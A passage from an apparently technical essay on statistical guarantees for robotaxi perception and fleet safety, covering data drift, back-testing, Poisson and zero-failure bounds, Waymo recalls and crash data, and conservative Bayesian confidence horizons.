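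The fourth kind is a new type of object that isn't on the detector's list of classes. Hodge and colleagues depict this as a form of label shift, but it affects a guarantee differently because no test has measured an error rate for it. The backlight-prone detector has an overall rate of 0.89 per 10,000. If it were late in every encounter with some new kind of road user, about 91 such encounters a month, or three a day, would raise that rate to the bound. Even a prompt detection may not help if the label is wrong. If a detector labels an electric-scooter rider as a pedestrian, the planner will assume a walking pace of about 1.4 metres a second, but the rider may be moving at nearly 7 metres a second (15 mph).

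A model can encounter unfamiliar objects even when the world hasn't changed. Hodge and colleagues contrast a Chinese traffic sign, which lies outside the ODD of a car built for Europe, with a rare European sign that appeared in too few training images for the model to learn it. The rare sign was already on the roads at release, so the model had this weakness from the start, although the operator may discover it much later.

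*Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) points out that shifts also tend to occur together. Snow changes how every image looks, keeps cyclists at home, and hides the lane markings that determine where the vehicle should drive.

### An inventory by time scale

Abrecht and colleagues note that shifts run on different time scales, and give the seasons, ageing sensors, and changes in fashion and technology as examples. For the pedestrian detector, the operator's list might begin like this:

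| Time scale | What changes | Effect on the detector | Where the operator can look |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hours | Nightfall, low sun, rain, closing time at the bars | More encounters in poor light and with people who move unpredictably | Sunset tables, weather records, ride bookings |
| Months | Day length, winter coats, school terms, roadworks | Different clothing and ages; people walking in the road around barriers | Last year's logs, school calendars, roadworks permits |
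| Years | Ageing cameras, new kinds of vehicle, new signs and laws | Blurrier images, unknown objects, outdated labels | Calibration records, sales figures, published rules |
| No warning | Power cuts, floods, a knocked camera | Many unusual encounters at once, or one vehicle with bad images | Records of past emergencies, drills, vehicle inspections |

A three-month window contains about 90 nights, so changes within the day largely average out if the test included day and night in the right proportions. Seasonal changes don't, because the window covers only a quarter of the yearly cycle. A test from April to June is in the wrong season for a guarantee that covers October to December. Slow changes have little effect within one window. If ageing cameras doubled the rate of late detections evenly over four years, three months would raise it by about 6%.

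The list should also include faults in the vehicle. Hodge and colleagues mention blurred cameras and sensor mountings that degrade and vibrate. They also mention a software module that uses Celsius when the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit, a fault that engineers can introduce in an afternoon.

Deployment itself causes further changes. When a taxi service expands, P(x) changes on the day the first taxi enters the new district. *Boreas Road Trip* (Lisus, Papais and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of methods that estimate a vehicle's motion and position, using 643 km of driving recorded on nine routes. Many methods that did well on simple roads got significantly worse on the harder routes. The tests didn't cover pedestrian detection, but they suggest that a score from one district may not hold in the next.

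Road users may also adapt to the taxis. A vehicle at 30 mph needs about 37 metres to stop comfortably, so if someone steps out 50 metres ahead, the detector has about a second before the detection counts as late. If people learn that the taxis always stop and begin stepping out at 40 metres, the detector has only a fifth of a second. The pedestrians would look the same as before, but a test set recorded before the service opened wouldn't contain their new habit. The operator can look for this change by comparing how far ahead of the taxis people step out each month in old and new parts of the service area.

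### How much performance models lose

Driving data show that the loss of accuracy depends strongly on which condition changes. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) tested camera-based driving models in closed loop, changing one condition at a time and measuring how far accuracy fell from its level in conditions like those in training.

| Change from training to test | Drop in accuracy |
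| --- | --- |
| Dry to rain | 6.9% |
| Summer to autumn | 9.6% |
| Cars to animals as the other road user | 10.3% |
| Summer to spring | 15.2% |
| Day to night | 31.0% |
| Rural to urban | 31.2% |
| Night to day | 67.4% |
| Autumn to spring | 84.6% |

Models trained on night-time data lost more than twice as much performance by day as daytime models lost at night, so the direction of the change matters. Models trained on autumn data also lost far more performance in spring than models trained on summer data, although less time separates autumn from spring. An operator therefore can't calculate a monthly rate of decay by dividing one of these losses by the number of months. The figures also describe driving as a whole and don't show how many pedestrians a detector would find late.

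Weather may still matter for object detectors, even though rain had little effect on these driving models. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) reports that large driving datasets consist mostly of clear daytime scenes, so a detector's average score on one is a poor guide to how it will perform in a foggy month.

The longest month-by-month records of object detection come from fixed cameras. *Seasons in Drift*, an early benchmark, used eight months of thermal images from one location and related detection performance to the weather, the time of day and how busy the scene was. A later version covered 188 days between May 2020 and April 2021 on the harbour front in Aalborg, Denmark (ChaLearn, *Long-Term Thermal Imaging (LTD, ECCV'22)*). The current version, *LTDv2* (2025), has more than a million frames from nine months and almost 7 million annotations. The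 *Robust Thermal Image Object Detection Challenge* (2026), which was based on LTDv2, scored detectors for each month as well as overall.

One detector tested on these images had a mean average precision of 0.610 in February and 0.438 in April, a fall of 28% that the overall score of 0.505 does not show. This result supports reporting monthly scores, but it is weaker evidence of how much performance the taxi would lose, because a thermal camera fixed above a scene is very different from a colour camera on a moving taxi.

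Research on shift over longer periods has mostly used other kinds of data. Wild-Time organised naturally occurring shifts by time, which its 2021 predecessor WILDS had not done, and Holzinger and Colletti have since extended the approach to more types of model. One of their tasks is to classify the sex of American high-school students from portraits taken between 1905 and 2013. They trained each model on portraits up to a given year and tested it on later years. The best convolutional networks, a standard type of image model, scored about 92.8% on portraits from the period they were trained on and about 79% on later ones. A much simpler network scored 69.3% on portraits from its training period and only 7.1 points lower on later ones.

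Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the model with the best score at training time is often the least robust after deployment, and advise considering the time until the next retraining when choosing a model. This advice is sound, but it could be misapplied by choosing a model only because its accuracy declines slowly. In their results, the convolutional network lost more accuracy than the simple model but was still about 17 points more accurate. An operator should therefore compare detectors by their expected error rate during the window. The loss also varies by task, and most types of model lost only about 3 points when sorting scientific abstracts by subject.

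None of these experiments follows a pedestrian detector on a moving car through a full year, so the operator has to measure the decay on its own data.

### Back-testing

In a back-test, engineers choose a past date, train the detector only on recordings from before it, and test the detector on recordings from the months that followed. They also have to fix everything else at that date, including the confidence setting and any choice between models. If they pick the setting that works best on the later months, they have used information from the future.

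Splitting the recordings at random would make the test unreliable because, as Abrecht and colleagues warn, nearly identical images from one sequence can end up in both the training and the test data. *TEMPEST* (2026) shows how much a random split can inflate the scores of models that identify who is driving from vehicle data. An existing model, DriverRep, was 99.89% accurate with a random split but only 33.35% accurate when trained on earlier data and tested on later data. The paper's new model fell only from 99.99% to 91.21%, so the random split had hidden a large difference between the two models. Some of DriverRep's drop may reflect the loss of clues specific to particular trips rather than change over time, but either way its random-split score did not predict its accuracy on later data.

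Engineers repeat the back-test with several cut-off dates and arrange the results in what Holzinger and Colletti call a temporal drift matrix. Each row is a model trained up to one date, and each column is a later test period. Suppose the operator has more than two years of records before the first cut-off and gets these invented results, in late detections per 100,000 encounters:

| Trained on data up to | April–June | July–September | October–December | January–March |
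| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End of March | 40 | 43 | 66 | 61 |
| End of June | | 40 | 63 | 58 |
| End of September | | | 60 | 55 |

The detector's rate rises from 40 to 66 late detections per 100,000 in six months (top row), mostly because of the dark months, which affect old and new detectors alike. The October–December column shows that even a detector trained up to the end of September has a rate of 60. Being six months older adds only 6, or about 1 a month, so the top row alone overstates how quickly the detector decays. Retraining would remove those 6 but leave the autumn peak.

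The next step is to find the uncertainty in that rate. With 300,000 encounters in the quarter, the March detector is late 198 times and the September detector 180 times. Both ran on the same recordings, so the encounters in which they agree cancel out. Suppose 30 encounters defeat only the March detector and 12 defeat only the September one. Then:

difference = 30 − 12 = 18 late detections

standard error = √(30 + 12) ≈ 6.5

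95% interval = 18 ± 1.96 × 6.5, or about 5 to 31

Dividing by three and then by six months gives an increase of 0.3 to 1.7 late detections per 100,000 encounters for each month of the detector's age. If validation takes three months, the detector is three months old on the first day of the window, so the operator should add about 1 to 5 to last autumn's figure of 60. The total of about 61 to 65 is well below the bound of 100.

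The interval covers only chance variation within that one quarter. It is too narrow if the late detections cluster, for instance if 10 of the 30 happened at one badly lit crossing. It also doesn't isolate the effect of age, because the September detector was trained on six more months of data. Holzinger and Colletti train their models on all the data up to each date, so their matrices combine the benefits of newer data and more data. To separate the two, engineers can train every model on the same amount of data, such as the 24 months up to its date.

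Short records can also make it impossible to tell long-term growth from seasonal variation, as *CESNET-TimeSeries26* (2026) shows with computer-network traffic. Over 40 weeks, the long-term growth in traffic came to about 0.65 terabytes a day, which was smaller than the uncertainty in the seasonal pattern. Over 2.7 years, it came to about 2.3 terabytes a day and was clearly distinguishable. To measure how a model's performance declines over time, the researchers trained one on a complete year of data and then tested it, without retraining, on consecutive 30-day blocks for 20 months. The robotaxi operator could copy that test design directly.

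Sometimes a model's age hardly matters. *Detecting Intentional AIS Shutdown in Open Sea Maritime Surveillance* (2023), a study of ships' radio position reports, compared a model trained only on January data with models retrained every month. The January model did slightly worse, mostly from June to September, but the gap had almost closed by December. A straight line fitted to the first eight months would have wrongly predicted a steady decline.

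A new operator won't have two or three years of records. It can back-test on recordings from another city, but it has to assume that the two cities' seasons and streets affect the detector similarly. Old recordings may also come from different cameras. Back-testing a planner also requires a simulator. No back-test can measure the effect of events that didn't occur during the recorded period.

### Vehicles that met conditions they handled badly

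A rare weakness that was present at release can look like a later decline in performance. Suppose a detector fails in a situation that comes up once in 5 million miles. A million miles of testing has an 82% chance of missing it, but the hypothetical fleet will meet it about every five months. If testing misses it, the failures first appear after release even though the detector's performance hasn't declined. The operator therefore has to determine whether each failure comes from a change in the world or from a weakness that was already there.

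Waymo's recalls and incidents from 2025 and 2026 show how much the type and speed of change after release can vary. Much of this account comes from Waymo itself, including its recall reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator.

In the school bus case, the software changed. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights. Waymo's vehicles did stop, but some drove on too early. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software had long included features to keep the vehicles out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' behaviour. As a result, the system sometimes treated a stopped taxi as blocking the school bus and moved the taxi on.

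Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September and recorded the first known event on 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October, and the corrected software had reached all 3,067 vehicles by 17 November. The vehicles had no collisions but received 12 citations. The faulty software was on the road for about two months, most of a three-month window.

The correction didn't end the violations. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo taxi in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus on 12 January 2026 and prompted a remote worker to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No" and the taxi drove past. The vehicle's human backup made this error, so the August release doesn't explain every case. The Straits Times'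 *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA began investigating in November 2026 whether the remedy was adequate, because most of the incidents had happened after it. Waymo replied that it had significantly improved the vehicles' behaviour and had received no citations since March.

The San Francisco power cut of December 2025 changed driving conditions suddenly. Nearly a third of the city lost power, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's vehicles could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 that Saturday. But a vehicle would occasionally send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting vehicles added to the congestion.

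Waymo had introduced these confirmations during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. The weakness was therefore old, but it grew with the fleet, and only a large emergency exposed it. A test of one vehicle at one dark junction would have passed. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society published a comment on another effect of scale, in which some robotaxis were blocking others, a problem that is hard to resolve if the system treats each vehicle as independent.

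Floods exposed a long-standing weakness in Waymo's taxis. On 20 April 2026, an empty one came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and kept going. WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) reports that the water swept the car away in San Antonio, Texas, and that another empty taxi had needed rescuing from high water there 16 days earlier.

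NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles and systems dating back to March 2022. Heavy rain triggered the failure, in which a vehicle drove into floodwater that its perception system had detected. Flooding was already a known hazard, and a guarantee limited to perception could have held throughout. Waymo responded the same day by restricting where and when its vehicles drove if faster roads were at risk of flooding.

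Any list of monthly changes would include roadworks, yet Waymo's vehicles had trouble with them. In six events in April 2026, Waymo vehicles in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones. In May, seven Waymo vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes under construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says the system either failed to recognise the construction zone or put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards. The Phoenix closures were planned in advance, so the operator could have known their dates and places. Although the individual sites had changed, the inability to deal with such sites was a weakness in the system.

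Waymo updated the software in June and resumed freeway driving. In November, California barred Waymo's vehicles from the state's freeways after a series of incidents in construction zones, and the company stopped freeway driving nationwide. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo also filed a new recall over closed lanes and was still developing a remedy. A second recall that day followed a collision in which a Waymo vehicle obeyed a police officer's directions, and then something briefly blocked its view of the officer.

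## Turning test and road evidence into a claim about future driving

If a fleet keeps the same software, sensors and streets after release, and meets each kind of situation as often as it did in testing, its past driving is a fair sample of its future driving, and the main uncertainty comes from the size of the sample. Late detections are common enough that a modest test can put an upper limit on their rate. Fatal crashes are so rare that even the largest driverless fleet has barely enough miles to compare its fatal crash rate with that of human drivers. For events that rare, an operator can instead claim that none will happen for a stated period.

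### An upper bound from counted errors

Before release, the robotaxi operator's test vehicles record 34,000 relevant pedestrian encounters in about 340,000 miles, and reviewers find 10 late detections. The observed rate is 2.9 per 10,000, but a worse detector could have been lucky. The operator therefore looks for the rate at which a test of this size would produce 10 or fewer late detections only 5% of the time. If late detections are rare and independent, their number follows the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events. A Poisson count that averages 16.96 comes out at 10 or below 5% of the time, so:

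95% upper bound = 16.96 / 34,000 ≈ 5 late detections per 10,000 encounters

The bound of 5 late detections per 10,000 encounters is half the operator's limit of 1 per 1,000. Over a three-month window of 300,000 encounters, the promise permits 300 late detections. A detector exactly at the bound would average 150, with a 5% chance of exceeding about 170. The operator has to fix the number of test encounters in advance, because if it keeps testing until the bound looks good enough, the bound will be wrong more than 5% of the time.

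The same test provides much weaker evidence about children, for whom the operator set a separate limit of 1 late detection per 1,000 encounters. If 2% of the encounters involve children, the test includes only 680 encounters with children. Even if none of these has a late detection, the upper bound is 3.0 / 680, or 4.4 per 1,000. To support the limit, the operator needs about 3,000 encounters with children and no late detections. That requires either 150,000 encounters overall or a test designed to include more children.

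Counting camera frames instead of encounters overstates the sample size, because misses cluster within an encounter and each further frame of the same person adds little information. At ten frames a second, a five-second encounter produces 50 frames, so 34,000 encounters produce 1.7 million. Suppose a detector finds the pedestrian in every frame of 20 such encounters. If the 1,000 frames were independent, the upper bound on the miss rate would be 0.3%. But the sample contains only 20 pedestrians, so the upper bound on the share of pedestrians the detector fails to recognise is 14%.

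Encounters can also be dependent. If all 10 late detections happened at one badly lit crossing on one evening, they are effectively one event that produced ten errors. The upper bound for one observed event is 4.74 events. At ten errors per event, that is 47 late detections, or 14 per 10,000, so the detector would fail the test even though the count is still 10. Reviewers should therefore record where and when each late detection occurred, and the operator should spread its test driving over many places and days.

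### The zero-failure rule

For a whole vehicle, the events that matter most may not have happened at all during testing. If the chance of a failure is p per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, a fleet needs enough failure-free miles that a vehicle with rate p would have had at most a 5% chance of completing them:

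e^(−pn) = 0.05, so n = 3.0 / p

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the American research organisation RAND, is the best-known application of this rule. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles (3.0 / 0.0000000109) without a death to show that it was no worse. *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian* (Smith, 2018) quotes the report's estimate that 100 vehicles driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

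The number of test miles needed depends on what counts as a failure. Driverless Future, a website on self-driving cars, argues that RAND should have counted fatal crashes rather than deaths, since one crash can kill several people for reasons unrelated to the driver. The correction is fair but small, because the site's own figure of 67 million miles at 50% confidence corresponds to about 290 million at 95%.

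Showing that a fleet is better than human drivers takes far longer than showing that it is no worse, unless the difference is large. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's figure of 5 billion miles to demonstrate a 20% improvement. It criticises RAND for using the Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes, and proposes a method for counts from zero to ten. This criticism does not apply to the 275 million figure, which depends only on the probability of seeing no failures.

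### What the driverless mileage supports

RAND announced its report under the headline *Autonomous vehicles cannot be test-driven enough miles to demonstrate their safety* (2016). The miles have since come from a commercial taxi service rather than test driving. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) reports that Waymo's vehicles had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025, and Waymo puts the total at 271.3 million by the end of June 2026. At more than 4 million miles a week, the fleet would have passed 275 million in early July.

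The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes three fatal crashes that involved a Waymo vehicle, none of them apparently the Waymo's fault. An empty Waymo was among the vehicles in a San Francisco collision in January 2025, and a motorcyclist in Arizona hit a Waymo later that year. In August 2026, a car in Dallas struck a man and threw him into a Waymo, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026).

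If the first two were the only fatal crashes up to June 2026, the upper bound is 6.30 / 271.3 million, or 2.3 per 100 million miles. A suitable human figure comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, counted 4,895 involvements of human drivers in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles on surface streets in four of Waymo's areas, which is 2.2 per 100 million. Waymo's observed rate of 0.7 is a third of the human rate, but its upper bound is slightly above the human rate, so the data don't quite establish that the fleet is involved in fewer fatal crashes per mile than human drivers. Waymo also says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

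The evidence on less severe crashes is much stronger. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone than human drivers would have had over the same distance. It reports 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, where human drivers would have had about 93. It also reports 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, with 3 crashes against an expected 58. Even at the upper bound of that estimate, Waymo's rate of serious crashes is about a seventh of the human rate. Teoh and colleagues got a similar result from about 50 million miles driven up to the end of 2024. They read the crash narratives, kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, and found that Waymo's rate was 68% below that of human drivers.

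These comparisons can mislead if the two sides count differently. American police data for 2022 contain 5.9 million crashes but 10.5 million crashed vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet operator counts its own vehicles that crash, so it has to compare itself with the second rate. Reporting rules also change over time. The Los Angeles Times reports that Waymo's crashes fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than 6 in 2026. But regulators stopped requiring reports of many very minor incidents in June 2025, which may explain some of that fall.

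Counting every crash regardless of fault avoids arguments about blame, but the count then depends on other people's driving as well as the vehicle's. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 in which someone was hurt or an airbag deployed. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind.

The count can also leave out harm that the vehicle helped cause. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it wasn't qualified to drive on, where it stopped in a lane. A driver steering around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, because police data don't count untouched vehicles either. That makes the comparison fair, but an operator that promises to avoid causing crashes needs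 to count the October crash.

### Pooling cities and software releases

The 271.3 million miles come from five areas and many software releases. The table shows how much evidence on serious crashes each area provides. The crash counts are calculated from Waymo's published rates and mileages, and each upper bound uses only that area's data.

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Crashes with a serious injury or death | 95% upper bound per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
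| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| All | 271.3 | 3 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Waymo reports a 100% reduction for Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two such crashes there. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had no such crashes about 15% of the time. Applying the pooled bound of 0.03 to Atlanta assumes that Atlanta is like the other four areas, and there is too little data from Atlanta to check that assumption.

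Rates of more frequent types of crash do differ between areas. Waymo has 0.86 crashes with any injury per million miles in Los Angeles and 0.52 in Austin, compared with 0.67 for all areas pooled, so a promise about Los Angeles based on the pooled figure would be too optimistic. Teoh and colleagues found Waymo's rate 76% below the human one in Phoenix, 35% below in San Francisco and 3% above in Austin. The Austin figure rests on two crashes in about half a million miles. Its 95% interval runs from 0.4 to 13 per million, so Waymo's true rate there could be well below or well above the human one. Teoh and colleagues warn that their overall result may not apply to places where Waymo has yet to deploy.

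A pooled rate also averages over software releases, weighted by miles. About four-fifths of the miles that Teoh and colleagues studied date from 2024, so their pooled rate mostly reflects recent releases. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024. That could be a real improvement, but with 16 crashes in 2023 and 47 in 2024, chance alone could also produce a gap of that size.

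Pooling miles from earlier releases can hide a bad new release. At 4 million miles a week, a release drives 20 million miles in five weeks. If it has no serious crashes in that time, the upper bound on its own serious-crash rate is 0.15 per million miles, five times the pooled bound. A release with a true rate of 0.1 per million miles, roughly nine times Waymo's observed rate, would have a 14% chance of having no serious crashes in those five weeks.

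Waymo defends pooling miles from different releases by arguing that smaller groups have less statistical power, and that researchers have long combined data from different versions, and even different manufacturers, to study safety features such as automatic emergency braking. This defence works for estimating the technology's effect so far, which is the purpose of those studies. Waymo uses its safety case to judge whether a new release is safe enough. A performance guarantee covers one release over a future period, so pooled miles support it only if that release is at least as safe as the average of its predecessors. The August 2025 release, which led Waymo's taxis to pass stopped school buses, shows that an operator can't assume this.

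### Starting from what engineers already believe

The zero-failure rule ignores what engineers learned about a vehicle before road testing, through simulation, code review and closed-track driving. Bayesian inference uses this evidence to set a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates, and then updates the prior as the vehicle drives. But a full prior needs a probability for every possible rate, and nobody can derive all of those from code reviews and simulations. People often choose a mathematically convenient curve instead, and the conclusion can then depend on which curve they choose.

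Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) asks for only a few beliefs that an assessor can justify. It then considers every prior compatible with them and reports the worst conclusion. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, give an example for RAND's target. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a vehicle is about a hundred times safer than the target. In the worst case, the other 10% of the probability sits just above the target, where the vehicle fails to meet it but rarely enough to look safe. A vehicle at that rate has a 47% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, and one that is a hundred times safer has a 99% chance. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the target is met after 69 million such miles:

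0.9 × 0.99 / (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.47) ≈ 0.95

The test requires 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's distance, but that is still far more than anyone can drive before launch. The assessor also has to be 90% sure, before the test begins, of a claim far stronger than the conclusion.

Bishop and colleagues therefore ask whether a fleet will have an accident within a limited period. Someone deciding whether to run the fleet for another year wants to know this about that year, and the rate per mile is only a step towards the answer. A claim about a limited period is also easier to support, because it doesn't require evidence that the fleet could drive safely for billions of miles. They use "mishap" for whichever event the claim is about, such as a fatal crash or any crash due to the design of the self-driving function.

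The percentage also has a different meaning in this kind of prediction. It is the probability that no mishap will happen, given the assessor's prior belief and the record so far. For the late detections, 95% described how rarely the method approves a bad detector.

### The worst-case bound

The simplest form of the method needs only the prior probability P that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap. A system without such a fault never has a mishap. With probability 1 − P, the system has such a fault, and each trip or mile carries some unknown chance q of a mishap. The assessor makes no claim about how large q is.

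Suppose the fleet has driven T miles without a mishap and is to drive another k × T. A faulty system gets through the past miles with probability x = (1 − q)^T, and through the past and future miles together with probability x^(k+1). By Bayes' theorem, the chance of no mishap in the future miles is:

R = [P + (1 − P) × average of x^(k+1)] / [P + (1 − P) × average of x]

The averages run over the possible values of q. The assessor doesn't know how q is distributed, so the next step is to find the distribution that makes R smallest. For any given average of x, the average of x^(k+1) is lowest when x has only one value, because the curve of x^(k+1) bends upwards. The worst prior therefore puts all of the remaining probability on a single q:

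R(x) = [P + (1 − P) x^(k+1)] / [P + (1 − P) x]

If x is close to 1, the fault is so mild that it will hardly ever cause a mishap. If x is close to 0, the fault is so severe that it would almost certainly have shown itself already. The most dangerous fault lies in between, and setting the derivative of R(x) to zero locates it:

k(1 − P) x^(k+1) + (k + 1) P x^k = P

At that value of x, the bound simplifies to R = (k + 1) x^k. When the future period is as long as the past one (k = 1), R = 2√P / (1 + √P).

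For P = 0.92 and k = 5, the equation gives x = 0.692, so R = 6 × 0.692⁵ = 0.952. The worst-case fault therefore had a 69% chance of causing no mishap so far. The clean record lowers the probability that a fault exists from 8% to 5.7%. If the fault exists, it has an 84% chance of causing a mishap over the next period of driving, which covers five times as many miles. The overall risk of a mishap in that period is therefore 5.7% × 84%, or 4.8%.

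With k = 6, R falls to 0.949, just below the required 95%. The confidence horizon is the amount of future operation that the record supports at the required confidence. It is therefore a little over five times past operation, and Bishop and colleagues use five.

The bound depends on the ratio k, not on the length of the past period, so with the same P, a thousand clean miles give as much confidence in the next five thousand as a million give in the next five million. R also never falls below P, however large k becomes. Someone who wants 95% confidence over a future period a hundred times as long as the past one needs a P of almost 0.95, so the clean record adds almost nothing.

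### From miles to months

A horizon in miles has to be converted to a date before anyone can use it, and the conversion depends on the size of the fleet. If the fleet size is constant, the multiplier k is the same in months as in miles, so with k = 5, two months of failure-free driving support a claim about the next ten months.

A growing fleet uses up its horizon faster. Suppose a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, starting from none. The fleet's size then grows in proportion to time t, and its total mileage in proportion to t². The fleet reaches the horizon when its total mileage is k + 1 times what it was at time t. If h is the time remaining until then:

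(t + h)² = (k + 1) t², so h = (√(k + 1) − 1) × t

For k = 5, the multiplier is √6 − 1, or about 1.45, so a year of clean driving supports a claim about almost another year and a half instead of five years. The rate of production cancels out, as long as it stays constant. The table gives the prior probability P that Bishop and colleagues calculate for several multipliers.

| Future miles as a multiple of past miles (k) | P needed for 90% confidence | P needed for 95% | P needed for 99% | Multiplier in calendar time if the fleet grows linearly |
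| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.45 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 2.32 |

The fleet of 200 robotaxis drives 3 million miles in three months. After one clean month, k is 3, so the operator needs a P of 0.90 for 95% confidence in the next three months. A P of 0.82 is enough after three clean months, and 0.50 is enough after fifteen. If the operator doubles the fleet after the first month, it will drive 6 million miles in the next three months, so k is 6 and a P of 0.92 is slightly too low.

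Moving from a pilot to series production shortens the horizon more. Bishop and colleagues imagine vehicles for a restricted site such as a mine, with P = 0.92. Five of them run for 24 months without a mishap. These 120 vehicle-months support another 600, which five vehicles would take ten years to use up. Then the factory starts delivering 10 vehicles a month. Over the next ten months, the original five use 50 vehicle-months and the new ones use 10 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 550, so the horizon falls to 10 months. If the factory instead delivers 3 vehicles a month for the first year and 10 a month after that, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months.

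In both cases, the horizon then grows again as long as no mishap occurs. An operator can therefore choose a growth rate that keeps the horizon longer than the time the operator needs to make its next decision. Later jumps in production have a similar effect. In another example, production has run steadily for five years and the horizon is 7.2 years. Opening a second, identical factory cuts the horizon to 5.8 years.

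A real fleet can cover such a horizon quickly. Waymo's vehicles took years to drive their first 127 million miles, up to September 2025, but only about eight months to drive the next 127 million. The eight-month figure is an estimate based on Waymo's reported totals of 220 million miles at the end of March 2026 and 271.3 million at the end of June.

### Whether the assumptions hold

The bound treats miles or trips as independent trials, each with the same chance of a mishap. Real trips aren't independent, because two hundred taxis run the same software and a storm or a power cut affects many of them at once. Bishop and colleagues argue that independence is an acceptable approximation when mishaps are rare. The lack of independence is also less of a concern because only the ratio of future to past operation affects the bound. An assessor who thinks single miles are too closely related can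 therefore use whole days of fleet driving as the trials and get the same k.

This can't correct for differences between past and future driving. Bishop and colleagues call it essential that both have the same mix of conditions, and warn against using summer driving to predict winter driving. They also note that a single test vehicle can't sample all the regions where a fleet will drive. Waymo's benchmark comparison covers surface streets, so it doesn't support a claim about freeways, however many miles it includes.

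The chance of a mishap also has to stay constant, which requires that neither the vehicle nor its use changes. Bishop and colleagues think this is realistic for machines in factories and mines, where engineers traditionally avoid changing safety-critical functions. For cars on public roads, they expect it to hold only in the short periods between software upgrades. They argue that old evidence remains usable if the developer can show that each upgrade is at least as safe as the version before, because any error would then make the claim too pessimistic. Showing this is a large task, and is part of deciding whether to renew a guarantee. The claim must also allow separately for changes in streets and seasons.

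The weakest point is P, the probability that the system has no fault that could cause a crash. Hardly anyone would put it at 92% for a complex system built on machine learning, and Bishop and colleagues don't claim that figure for cars in ordinary traffic. They also point out that careful development has produced badly flawed systems. The early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

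They offer two ways to get a defensible P. One is to base it on a separate safety monitor, a subsystem that watches for danger and can brake the vehicle. In a mine, a monitor that stops for any obstacle ahead may be simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly. Dangers in city traffic are much harder to recognise and avoid, and a taxi that stopped for every possible one could not get its passengers to their destinations.

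The other is to replace "no fault" with "a mishap rate so low that it hardly matters over the period". In the example, an assessor is 80% sure that a car causes at most one accident per 100 million kilometres, and requires 90% confidence in a trial without accidents. The table gives k = 3 for these values. One car drives for a month, then three cars for a month, then nine. That totals 13 vehicle-months, which supports another 39, or 4.3 months for nine cars. At 10,000 km per car per month, the tolerated rate adds at most a 1% risk over the first 100 vehicle-months, well below the 10% allowed.

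The approximation fails for a commercial fleet. The 200 robotaxis cover about 4.8 million kilometres in a three-month window. A rate of one accident per 100 million kilometres gives a 4.8% chance of at least one accident over that distance, nearly all of the 5% risk that a 95% claim allows. The operator would have to be about 90% sure of a rate ten times lower, and no test it can afford before launch could show that directly.

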